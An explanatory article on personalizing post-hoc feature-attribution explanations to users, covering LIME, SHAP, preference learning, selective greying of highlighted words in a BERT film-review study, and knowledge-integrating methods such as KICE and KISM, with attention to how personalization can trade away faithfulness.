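# Personalizing feature-attribution explanations to user preferences

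## Feature attribution, preference feedback and faithfulness

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained machine-learning model's output, produced afterwards without changing the model. The most common form is the feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its contribution to one output. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application based on income, age and past defaults, an attribution might assign most of the rejection to the defaults. The features are usually words in text classifiers and often patches of similar pixels in image classifiers.

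An attribution method normally gives everyone the same scores for the same output. Since 2022, a few research groups have tried to tailor the explanation to each reader, using what readers say they know, how they rate explanations, or which of two explanations they pick. This personalization changes the explanation without changing the model being explained.

Schneider and Handali (2019) outlined the subject in *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning*, before most of these methods existed. They distinguished personalizing an explanation from personalizing the model itself, as in interactive machine learning, where a user's corrections change the model. Nearly all the personalized explanations in their review came from recommender systems, which already hold data on each user to make recommendations. Hardly anyone had collected data from readers to explain a model better to them.

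The distinction matters in practice when an expert finds an explanation absurd. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) points out that a perfectly faithful explanation can contradict what an expert knows. Its remedies include both building the expert's knowledge into the explanation and changing the model so that its explanations come closer to that knowledge. Changing only the explanation leaves any flaw in the model in place and may make it harder to see.

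### LIME and SHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple linear model to the explained model's behaviour near one input. The program makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words at random, and runs the explained model on each. It then looks for the linear model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

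Here f is the explained model, z is an altered copy of the input, and z′ lists which parts of the input survive in z. The weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. The weights of g are the explanation. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty so that no explanation could use more than K words. They wrote that K could be "as big as the user can handle", but kept it constant in their experiments.

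SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the output is the payoff. Write v(S) for the output one would expect knowing only the features in the set S, and n for the number of features. The score of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

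with the sum running over every set S that leaves out i. In words: add the features one at a time, note how much the output moves when i arrives, and average over all possible orders. The scores, together with the starting value when no feature is known, add up exactly to the model's output. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ values of v, so a variant called KernelSHAP estimates the scores with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's.

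Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions on an additive attribution. This result determines which scores are right only after someone has defined v(S), which means choosing what replaces the features treated as unknown.

### Several correct answers for one output

Feature-attribution methods commonly compare the real input with a reference input, called a baseline. For example, the model f = 2a + 3b outputs 14 at a = 4, b = 2. Against the baseline (0, 0), the attributions are (8, 6), because moving a from 0 to 4 adds 8 and moving b from 0 to 2 adds 6. Against the baseline (4, 0), the attributions are (0, 6), because a does not change. Both are correct, because the first explains why the output is 14 rather than 0, and the second why it is 14 rather than 8.

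Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a similar example with the product of two features, and conclude from their survey that every attribution method relies on assumptions. In their view, asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

Attribution methods often give conflicting explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on tabular data, text and images. On a classifier of news stories, most pairs of methods agreed on the positions of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both use the model's gradients, was 0.001. The team also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21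 of whom had encountered disagreements in their own work.

The same researchers then studied how people respond when explanation methods disagree. Twenty-five participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, each answered five prompts. Each prompt showed two methods' attributions side by side for one prediction by a neural network trained on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Participants judged how much the two explanations agreed. Those who saw a disagreement chose which explanation they would rely on, or answered "it depends", and gave a reason.

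In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed, but the researchers had picked the prompts, so this is weak evidence of how often explanations disagree in ordinary use. Of the reasons given for favoring a method, 33% concerned its theory or publication date, 32% its match with the participant's intuition, and 23% the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

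The 32% is notable because 20 of the 25 participants had used explanation methods in their work. Intuition here presumably means a sense of what makes people reoffend, which is different from what this network computed. The instruction to assume that the high-risk prediction was correct may have encouraged participants to substitute one for the other. It is also a small, early study.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) later explained much of the disagreement in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all approximate the model with a simple function around the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. The paper also proves that an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood will always fit badly in some other, unless the model is as simple as the explanation. The best explanation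 therefore depends on which neighbourhood is chosen.

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) trace disagreement between explanations to interactions and dependence among inputs. One of their examples contains the term 3X₁X₂, where X₂ is equally often 1 and −1. The effect of X₁ is zero when averaged over X₂, but large when X₂ is held at its actual value. Both results are correct, and splitting the data by the value of X₂ makes the two kinds of explanation agree.

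Some differences between explanations come from random sampling. Han and colleagues observe that the LIME implementations they know of skip the usual precautions against overfitting, so a score may partly reflect which altered copies of the input the program happened to draw. When explanations differ for this reason, a user who prefers one is choosing between chance results.

### What a system can change

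A system can personalize an explanation in four places. The table shows what each change could look like for f = 2a + 3b at (4, 2).

| What changes | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The question asked | Compare with (4, 0) instead of (0, 0), giving (0, 6) instead of (8, 6) | The reader does not know which comparison produced the scores |
| The method or its settings | Report the slopes (2, 3) instead of the contributions (8, 6) | The reader takes b to have contributed more than a |
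| The part shown | Show only a = 8 | The reader supposes that b did nothing |
| The wording | "a contributed somewhat more than b" | The sentence overstates or blurs the numbers |

Question and method are not always clearly distinct. Slopes measure the effect of a small further change in a or b, which one could fairly call another question. Whether the scores themselves change matters more than this distinction. Schneider and Handali list three properties of an explanation that a designer can adjust to the reader: its complexity, the decision information it puts first, and its presentation. Adjusting these mostly affects which information is shown and how. A new baseline or method changes the scores themselves, and the reader has no way of noticing.

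Each kind of change can be harmless. A loan applicant may want to be compared with someone on the same income who got the loan, while an auditor may want a comparison with the average applicant. Using a different baseline for each is honest as long as both know which baseline they are seeing. Defining when personalization stops being harmless requires more precise terms.

### Faithfulness, output agreement and plausibility

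An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model actually computed, and plausible to the extent that it looks right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for repeatedly confusing the two. They gave the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge has been given a false reason that is easy to believe, and they thought this might be the worst possible outcome.

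*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more exactly, relative to a set of interventions on the input and a tolerance for error. The scores must predict, within that tolerance, how the interventions change the output. The model's training must also have covered the kind of altered input the interventions create, since otherwise the test measures how the model behaves on inputs it was never trained on.

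The worked example passes the part about prediction. With (0, 0) as the baseline, setting a to 0 lowers the output by 8 and setting b to 0 lowers it by 6, matching the scores (8, 6). If the scores were swapped to (6, 8), they would still add up to 14, so the explanation would still give the right output, but it would be false about both features.

The swapped scores have output agreement, meaning the explanation predicts the same output as the model. This is weaker than faithfulness, though the literature confusingly uses "fidelity" for both. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the standard example. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but not race. Because both features correlate with race, a second model built on race could match many of the first model's predictions. Used as an explanation, it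 would wrongly attribute black defendants' predicted rearrests to their race. In Rudin's view, the news organization ProPublica made a similar mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

Experiments show that models can make the same prediction using different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of attributions for different models that had made the same prediction. Across 20 data sets, 76.8% of the pairs differed in at least one of the three most important features, and 8% had none of the three in common. In income data, an explanation of a logistic regression could list sex among the top three features when an explanation of a tree-based model with the same prediction did not. An explanation can therefore match a model's prediction but describe how a different model reached it.

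The explanation a user prefers may not be faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. A reader's approval therefore measures plausibility. Better performance on a task is also weak evidence of faithfulness. To show this, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

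Preference is an uncertain guide even to usefulness. In interviews for *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), 11 participants preferred explanations that marked important features, but 7 of them had done better with explanations that showed similar examples. The group is tiny, but most of these participants were wrong about their own performance.

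*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because the goal of convincing users conflicts with their interests. That seems too broad a criticism of personalization. When every candidate explanation is faithful, as (8, 6) and (0, 6) are when their baselines are stated, a preference can only select among true answers. The objection applies when candidates differ in faithfulness and the reader cannot tell which are more faithful.

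Rudin notes that an explanation completely faithful to a model would be the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and argue for assessing degrees of faithfulness instead. Those degrees are also hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that researchers rely on indirect tests whose results can vary between tasks or models.

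### Learning from preferences

Preference feedback includes ratings, rankings, pairwise choices, and critiques that show which explanations a user wants. Schneider and Handali list the user's effort and privacy among the things a designer must weigh, with effort ranging from answering a few simple questions to commenting carefully and repeatedly on proposed explanations. Choosing between two explanations is among the easiest tasks, since users don't have to rate how much they like either one.

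To learn from such choices, a program needs a utility function, a formula that scores explanations so that those the user prefers score higher. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of two candidate explanations, the chance that the user picks A is

P(A over B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

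The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal utilities give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference in utility, so adding ten points to every explanation's utility doesn't change it.

To fit the model, the program searches for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Often the utility u is a weighted sum of an explanation's properties, such as its length or whether it mentions a certain feature. The program then only has to learn the weights, and it can score explanations the user has never seen. Researchers can test the procedure on a simulated user, a program that chooses according to a hidden utility function, and check whether the learned function matches the hidden one.

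The model handles inconsistent choices well. If a user picks A over B four times in five, it gives A a utility about 1.4 higher than B's. It cannot represent circular preferences, where the user usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A, because no set of utilities produces that pattern.

A more serious problem for attributions is that the formula omits the explained model f. A user who believes that b ought to matter more than a may keep choosing (6, 8) over (8, 6), and the program will correctly learn that this user prefers the false attribution. Further choices make the estimate of that preference more precise but do not make the explanation more faithful. The program has to account for faithfulness separately, for instance by screening the candidates before the user sees them or by weighting a measured faithfulness score alongside the user's preference.

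## Greying out words that a reader considers irrelevant

A system can personalize an attribution without falsifying its scores by changing only which scores stand out. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Selective Explanations* for a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Their program learned which words a reader considers relevant to a review's sentiment and turned the other highlighted words grey.

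The idea comes from research on how people explain things to each other. A fatal car accident may have dozens of causes, but someone explaining it will mention only the few that suit the listener. Lai and colleagues drew on this research for three possible goals in selecting what to show. Relevance favours reasons the reader would consider important to the task. Abnormality favours reasons the reader would find surprising, which helps an engineer looking for a fault or an analyst hoping to learn something new. Changeability favours reasons the reader can do something about. For example, a rejected loan applicant can make fewer credit inquiries but can't easily earn much more. The experiments tested only relevance.

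### From ten reviews to a personal explanation

The team built the classifier by further training BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on 200 IMDb film reviews. It classified 85.2% of the test reviews correctly, while the best models at the time reached almost 95%. The team kept the training set small so that participants would have to judge each prediction carefully.

LIME, which estimates each word's contribution from altered copies of the review, then supplied the ten highest-scoring words. The program highlighted them in blue if they supported a positive prediction and in red if they supported a negative one, with darker shades for higher scores. One explanation could contain both colours.

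To find out what a participant considered relevant, the program first showed them ten other reviews. The team chose these with SP-LIME, a procedure from Ribeiro and colleagues that looks for reviews whose explanations together cover as many important words as possible. Repeated words don't add to the coverage, so the procedure avoids reviews with similar explanations. In the open-ended version, participants read each review and wrote down the words they considered important. Others used the critique version, where they saw LIME's ten words and marked "agree" or "disagree" for each.

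The program then had to extend these answers to reviews that the participant had not seen. For this the team trained a belief prediction model, which is a separate logistic regression for each participant. It represents a word w by an embedding e(w), a list of 100 numbers arranged so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. It then estimates

P(w is relevant) = σ(β · e(w) + c)

where σ is the sigmoid function, and the weights β and the constant c come from fitting the participant's labels. A participant who marks "superb" as relevant therefore also raises the estimate for "excellent", even if that word never came up. If the model predicted that one of LIME's ten words was irrelevant to the participant, the program turned that word grey.

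The team chose a simple model because each participant supplied only about 100 labels, but the model still has 101 parameters to estimate. It also classifies a word the same way in every context, so it treats "like" the same in "I like this film" and "it looks like a cartoon". The program only removes highlighting, so a relevant word stays unhighlighted if it isn't among the ten that LIME selected.

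Training a logistic regression requires examples of irrelevant words as well as relevant ones, but the open-ended answers contained no irrelevant ones. The critiques contained explicit disagreements, but these were unreliable because participants tended to reject words that went against the review's overall sentiment. Someone might reject "annoying" in a favourable review, although the word clearly bears on sentiment. For both kinds of input, the team therefore took a random sample of the words the participant had not selected, equal in number to those the participant had selected, and labelled them irrelevant.

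Using random words as negative examples usually works, since most words in a review carry no sentiment, but it can mislabel a relevant word that the participant overlooked. The risk is greater with open-ended input, where participants named an average of only 11.1 different words across the ten reviews, compared with 51.9 in the critique version. Adding an equal number of random words brings the open-ended total to about 22 labels, far short of 100.

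### The experiment with participants' own input

The first experiment had three groups of about 40 participants, 118 in total, recruited through the online platform Prolific. One group gave open-ended input, one gave critiques, and a control group gave no input and saw LIME's original highlights. Everyone then judged the same 20 new reviews with the help of the classifier's predictions and explanations.

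Half of the 20 predictions were wrong, whereas a random sample would have contained about three wrong ones. The team wanted more chances to observe over-reliance, which they measured as the share of wrong predictions that participants accepted. A participant who always followed the classifier would have had an over-reliance of 100% and judged only half of the reviews correctly.

Selective explanations had no statistically significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.09) or over-reliance (p = 0.06), though the open-ended group had the lowest accuracy and the highest over-reliance. Participants with selective explanations worked slightly faster, but not significantly so (p = 0.06), and the timing excluded the minutes they spent giving input. Compared with the control group, they found the work more mentally demanding, rated the AI as more useful and said they understood it better, although the difference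 in understanding was borderline for the open-ended group (p = 0.05).

Lai and colleagues looked into why accuracy had not improved. Mistakes were concentrated in two of the 20 reviews. Selective explanations reduced errors on those two but increased them on others, so a different set of reviews might have given a different result. The open-ended input also gave the belief models little information about negative reviews, because the ten words that participants in this group selected most often were all positive, such as "masterpiece" and "beautiful". The ten words that the program greyed out most often for this group included "best" and "like".

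The critiques produced a better list of relevant words, including "annoying", "waste" and "worst". But the ten words most often greyed out for the critique group included "bad", "not" and "no", which are hard to call irrelevant to sentiment. The belief models evidently made mistakes, so some of the greying reflected their errors rather than the reader's preferences. The study does not report how often the models predicted a participant's judgments correctly.

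### The experiment with a panel's input

The second experiment, with 161 new participants, omitted the input phase. The team trained a single belief model on the majority vote of the first experiment's critique group on each word, and used it for all selective explanations. These explanations were not personalized, since every participant who saw them got the same one for a given review.

Two groups judged the same 20 reviews as in the first experiment. Two other groups judged randomly drawn reviews, and half of the predictions were again wrong. In each pair, one group saw LIME's original highlights and the other saw the selective version. The table compares the selective and original explanations across both experiments.

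| Measure | Own input, same 20 reviews | Panel input, same 20 reviews | Panel input, random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No significant difference | No significant difference | Rose from 74.6% to 81.8% |
| Over-reliance | No significant difference | No significant difference | Fell from 44.4% to 31.5% |
| Time on task | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
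| Workload | Higher | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perceived usefulness | Higher | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perceived understanding | Higher (borderline for open-ended input) | Higher | Higher |

With random reviews, participants improved because they rejected more of the classifier's wrong predictions, not because they distrusted it in general. They agreed with 69.0% of all predictions when they saw the original explanations and 63.3% when they saw the selective ones. Because half of the predictions were wrong, these figures imply that agreement with correct predictions rose slightly, from 93.6% to 95.1%.

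The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use. If participants behaved the same way with a classifier that was right 85.2% of the time, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to about 91%. They might also check less carefully if mistakes were rarer. Since every group saw some explanation, the experiment can't show whether selective explanations are better than none. Lai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance even in judging sentiment, so greying out words may partly undo a harm caused by the original highlights.

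The improvement probably came about because the words people considered irrelevant had more often supported the classifier's mistake than the correct answer. Where the prediction was wrong, greying them out raised the share of highlighted words supporting the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. Most of the remaining highlights still supported the wrong answer, so participants must have been reading the reviews and not just counting colours.

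With the original 20 reviews, the panel's input again did not improve accuracy, and the trend was slightly negative. Lai and colleagues take this to confirm that those 20 reviews were unrepresentative. That is plausible, but the only evidence for the accuracy benefit is then a single comparison between two groups of about 40 people, neither of which had personalized explanations. The team did not test participants' own input with random reviews.

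### Selection and the chance to give input

Participants who gave their own input got a different explanation and a say in what it contained, while those who relied on the panel's input got only the different explanation. Perceived understanding rose in both cases, so the selection itself probably caused that improvement. Perceived usefulness and workload rose only when participants gave their own input, and Lai and colleagues attribute both changes to the input phase. They suggest that participants had got to know the task and liked having some control over the AI.

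This interpretation is reasonable, but it relies on comparing separate experiments that also differed in input quality. A cleaner test would include people who give input but still see LIME's original highlights. If they also rated the AI as more useful, the sense of control would be enough to explain the effect.

Participants only rated their own understanding on a five-point scale, which is weak evidence because an explanation with fewer coloured words may feel clearer without being better understood. *Editable XAI* (2026) measured users' understanding as well as their perceptions, and found that participants who could edit an AI's explanations understood the AI significantly better than those who could only read them. But editing also changed the explanations participants saw, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having control over them either.

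Whether to ask the individual or a panel depends on how much readers differ. Most English speakers agree that "waste" matters in a film review and "cast" does not, so a panel can save individual readers the effort. A panel would be much less useful for judging changeability, since loan applicants differ in what they can change about their finances. But individual input is unfair to people with little time or expertise, who will give poorer input and therefore get poorer explanations. A panel avoids this problem but may misrepresent readers who are unlike its members.

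### What happens to a word the model should not have used

Greying out a word that the reader considers irrelevant is a problem if the classifier relied on it. That reliance is a fault in the classifier, and greying out the word removes the highlight that showed it.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, explain why such signs matter. A model's explanation shows how the model reaches its answers, but not what the right answers are. They prove that, without assumptions about what people already know of the task, explanations can't help people find the model's errors. A person has to contrast the explanation with their own sense of what should matter. Lai and colleagues argue that grey words provide this contrast by marking where the classifier and the reader disagree.

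But the experiments by Chen and colleagues also suggest that greying out words could lead readers to accept wrong predictions. Participants were more likely to agree with a prediction when its explanation matched their intuitions. Greying out words that a reader considers irrelevant makes the coloured part of an explanation match the reader's intuitions more closely, whether or not the prediction is right.

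Film reviews provide realistic examples of faulty words. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found that simple linear classifiers trained on IMDb reviews treated "horror" and "script" as signs of a negative review, and "romantic" and "life" as signs of a positive one. They had people reverse the sentiment of reviews with as few changes as possible, which left most such words in place. The linear classifiers' accuracy fell from 80% on the original reviews to 51% on the rewritten ones, no better than guessing. BERT's accuracy fell less, from 87.4% to 82.2%, though it was trained on about 1,700 reviews, compared with only 200 in the study by Lai and colleagues.

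Suppose a classifier counts the word "horror" heavily against a film, but a reader considers it irrelevant because good horror films exist. The table shows invented scores for three short reviews, where a negative score supports a negative prediction. The classifier predicts "negative" for all three.

| Review | Prediction | Original scores | Still coloured after greying |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A beautiful horror film" | Wrong | horror −0.5, beautiful +0.3 | beautiful +0.3 |
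| "A dull horror film" | Right | horror −0.5, dull −0.1 | dull −0.1 |
| "A horror film that is never dull" | Wrong | horror −0.5, dull −0.1 | dull −0.1 |

Greying helps in the beautiful film example because the only word left coloured contradicts the prediction, which gives the reader a good reason to overrule it. Selective explanations seem to have reduced over-reliance in this way in the experiment with random reviews.

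For the dull film, the reader correctly accepts the prediction but misunderstands how the classifier made it. The classifier appears to have relied on "dull", but five-sixths of the negative score came from the genre. A reader who mostly sees reviews like this may come to trust a classifier that will fail on good horror films. For the film that is never dull, greying de-emphasizes the genre, which is the best clue to the mistake, and leaves "dull", which seems to justify the wrong prediction.

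Greying can therefore make wrong predictions easier to catch while making a faulty model harder to recognize. The experiments measured how often participants accepted wrong predictions, but did not test whether they could name a word the classifier should not have used.

Greying still leaves some faults visible. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* distinguishes intuitions about whether a feature is relevant from those about how it should affect the outcome. The belief prediction model learns only about relevance, so if the classifier counted "beautiful" against a film, the word would stay red and the reader could see the fault.

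Ribeiro and colleagues showed how much a reader can learn from a feature that seems irrelevant. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. A belief model that included the students' views on what makes an animal a wolf would have greyed out the snow.

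In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues used readers' judgments of relevance to repair the model. Their classifier sorted online newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy, but relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. Crowd workers marked the words they thought should not count, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. The retrained classifier was more accurate on web pages from outside the newsgroups. The workers judged relevance much as the participants who critiqued film-review explanations did. Greying out the marked words would have made them less noticeable, but the classifier would still have relied on them.

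### Grey, added highlights and abnormality

Lai and colleagues acknowledge a tension between selectivity and faithfulness. They say that selection should keep readers from being overwhelmed without deceiving them, and they offer three ways to reduce the tension.

Their own program greyed words out instead of hiding them, so readers could still see which ten words LIME had picked. But greying removed the colour that showed a word's direction and the shade that showed its strength. A grey "horror" no longer shows that the word counted against the film, or that it counted more than any other word. How much this matters depends partly on whether readers look at grey words at all, which the experiments did not measure.

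When faithfulness is critical, as in debugging, they recommend keeping the original explanation intact and adding another highlight to the words that match the reader's views. "Horror" would then stay dark red, and "dull" would be red with an extra mark. This keeps all of LIME's output but gives up the visual simplicity that may have made selective explanations feel easier to understand. If LIME's ten words misrepresent the classifier, neither version can correct that, and the study reports no test of how closely LIME's scores reflected what BERT computed.

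The third option is to select for abnormality. For debugging, *Selective Explanations* suggests asking engineers which features the model should not use, and then emphasizing those features. The belief prediction model could already do much of this, since the words it greys out for someone judging a review are roughly the ones an engineer would want to see first. Lai and colleagues expect critiques to work better than open-ended questions, because people will struggle to list in advance everything a model might wrongly use. They also suggest asking for critiques of cases the model got wrong, where abnormal features are more likely to appear.

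Abnormality solves the problem for readers who know they are looking for a fault. Someone deciding whether to accept a prediction has a harder task, because they need the relevant words to judge the review and the suspicious words to judge the classifier. The team did not test a display that emphasized both.

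## Letting users supply their knowledge or choose the word groups

Lai and colleagues had to predict which words a reader would consider relevant. A system can instead ask users what the explanation should contain. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2022) starts from a list of features the user knows and looks for an explanation that fits the list. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users divide a prompt into groups of words, then computes a score for each group.

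### Adding the user's knowledge to the search

Many explanation methods, including LIME, search for the candidate with the lowest cost. Jeyasothy and colleagues add a second cost for explanations that don't fit the user's knowledge. Their system returns

e* = argmin agg( penaltyₓ(e), incompatibilityₓ(e, E) )

where x is the input, e is a candidate explanation, E is the user's knowledge, and "argmin" picks the candidate with the lowest total. The penalty measures how poorly e explains the model. The incompatibility function measures how badly e fits E, and agg combines the two numbers into one.

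Two users can supply the same knowledge but want opposite explanations. *Génération d'explications post-hoc personnalisées* (Jeyasothy, 2024), a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, gives the example of a classifier that identifies a vegetable as a carrot. One explanation is that the vegetable is orange and sweet, and another is that it is rich in provitamin A and sucrose. Both users list colour and taste as their knowledge. The first is a layperson who listed the features they understand and wants the explanation that uses them. The second is an expert who already knows how colour and taste affect the prediction and wants to learn something else.

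Each aim has its own incompatibility function. Let Aₑ be the set of features that explanation e uses:

- To stay within the user's knowledge, count the features in Aₑ that are not in E.
- To add to the user's knowledge, count the features in Aₑ that are also in E.

The expert's aim resembles the abnormality goal of Lai and colleagues. The list alone doesn't show which aim a user has, so someone must ask the user. All the experiments in the 2022 paper and the thesis address the layperson's aim.

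### How the weight on knowledge changes the choice

Suppose the system explains the carrot prediction with a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the classifier near one input, as LIME's linear model does. The table shows three candidate surrogates, with invented numbers. The penalty is the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the surrogate does not reproduce. The incompatibility is the share of the surrogate's features that the layperson did not list.

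| Candidate | Features used | Penalty | Incompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | provitamin A, sucrose | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| B | colour, sucrose | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| C | colour, taste | 0.60 | 0.0 |

The simplest way to combine the columns is a weighted sum, penalty + λ · incompatibility, where a larger λ gives more weight to the user's knowledge. Other rules are possible, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of λ:

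| Rule | A | B | C | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | A |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | B |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.60 | C |
| Larger of the two numbers | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| Smaller of the two numbers | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.00 | C |

With λ = 1, the layperson gets an explanation that uses only familiar terms but misses 60% of what the classifier does near this input. Taking the smaller number is even riskier, because an explanation with no unfamiliar features scores a perfect zero however badly it describes the model. The expert faces no such conflict in this example, because the incompatibilities reverse under the expert's aim, making candidate A best on both counts.

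Users would find it hard to set λ themselves. Jeyasothy tried eleven evenly spaced values on each of two inputs. The explanation shifted gradually on one input, but on the other it hardly changed until λ rose from 1.2 to 1.5, when it became completely different, and no value of λ produced anything in between.

*Knowledge Integration in XAI with Gödel Integrals* (Jeyasothy, Rico and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rule with settings that are easier to understand. In the version the thesis tests most fully, the user sets a limit for each number. A candidate within both limits scores the smaller of its two numbers, a candidate that breaks both scores the larger, and a candidate that breaks only one scores the number over its limit. With limits of 0.25 on the penalty and 0.6 on incompatibility, candidates A, B and C score 1.00, 0.20 and 0.60, so the system chooses B. The penalty limit works as a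 minimum standard, but it isn't guaranteed, because the rule still returns a candidate when none meets it. In a test on 200 inputs, the rule found an explanation within both limits for 111, compared with 84 for a weighted sum.

### The cost for counterfactuals and for feature attributions

The 2022 paper applies the method to counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the prediction. In its example, a model predicts that a patient is at risk of diabetes. An ordinary counterfactual might be to lower the patient's blood sugar by 0.5 g/L and have them eat 50 g more carbohydrate. A patient who knows only about exercise and weight would get more use from advice to run 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kg.

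Here the penalty is the squared distance between the original input and the changed one, and the incompatibility is the same distance measured only along unfamiliar features. A change of 2 units in an unfamiliar feature gives a total of 4(1 + λ), while a change of 3 units in a familiar one gives 9. The familiar change has the lower total once λ exceeds 1.25. The KICE algorithm tests random points in a growing ellipse around the input until it finds one with a different prediction. The ellipse is narrower along the unfamiliar features, so the search reaches a change in a familiar feature before a change of the same size in an unfamiliar one.

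Jeyasothy and colleagues tested KICE on three standard data sets: half-moons (an artificial set with two features), Boston house prices, and breast cancer diagnoses. No real users took part. The team simulated a user's knowledge by training a small decision tree on each data set and treating the features it used as the familiar ones. KICE's suggestions were on average 16% to 31% further from the input, in squared distance, than the nearest counterfactual. But the part of that distance that came from changes to unfamiliar features fell by 43% on half-moons and by more than 80% on the other two. Allowing changes only to familiar features put the suggestions much further from the input, and on half-moons it left a fifth of the inputs with no counterfactual.

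None of this reduced faithfulness in the usual sense. KICE checks every suggestion against the model, so the suggested change alters the prediction whatever the value of λ. However, making the suggestion more familiar to the user requires a larger change.

Feature attributions are different. Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Personalising Post Hoc Explanations through User Knowledge Integration*, adapted LIME in a method called KISM. It fits a linear model e with weights wᵢ to altered copies z of the input, minimizing

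Σ (f(z) − e(z))² + Σ wᵢ² + λ Σ wᵢ²

where the last sum covers only the features that the user did not list. The first two terms are an ordinary version of LIME. The third shrinks the weights of unfamiliar features, so a larger λ can make the linear model fit the explained model less well. That loss of fit is a loss of faithfulness.

The thesis reports the loss for a simulated user who knows a single feature. The table gives the average penalty, which is almost entirely squared error, and the known feature's average rank by importance. The errors are comparable only within a row.

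| Data set | Penalty, LIME | Penalty, KISM | Penalty, known feature only | Position of known feature, LIME to KISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (2 features) | 247 | 255 | 341 | 1.6 to 1.6 |
| Boston (13 features) | 333 | 358 | 399 | 6.1 to 4.5 |
| Breast cancer (30 features) | 9.5 | 26.3 | 54.0 | 13.2 to 8.5 |

Jeyasothy concludes from a half-moons example that KISM incorporates the user's knowledge without sacrificing faithfulness. The penalty rose by only 3% in that example, but the known feature also hardly moved. The penalty rose by 7% on the Boston data and nearly tripled on the breast cancer data, where the known feature still ranked only eighth or ninth on average. For one group of homes in a Californian data set, with four known features, it rose by 10%. The thesis gives the weight λ as 500, but the totals it reports for every data set except half-moons imply about 2,000.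 Whichever value was used, the same weight led to very different increases in the penalty on different data sets.

### Replacing a feature with a familiar one

KISM's rationale is that features often overlap. According to the thesis, if vegetables rich in provitamin A are always orange, an explanation that cites colour is equivalent to one that cites provitamin A, and a layperson can understand the colour explanation. In the extreme case where two features always vary together, ordinary LIME with this penalty splits the weight equally between them, while KISM gives the familiar feature 1 + λ times as much weight as the other, with hardly any change in fit.

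But the two explanations differ on which feature the classifier uses. If the classifier uses only the level of provitamin A, painting a parsnip orange will not make it predict a carrot. The explanation based on colour would then agree with the classifier's output without being faithful, like the explanation based on race in Rudin's example.

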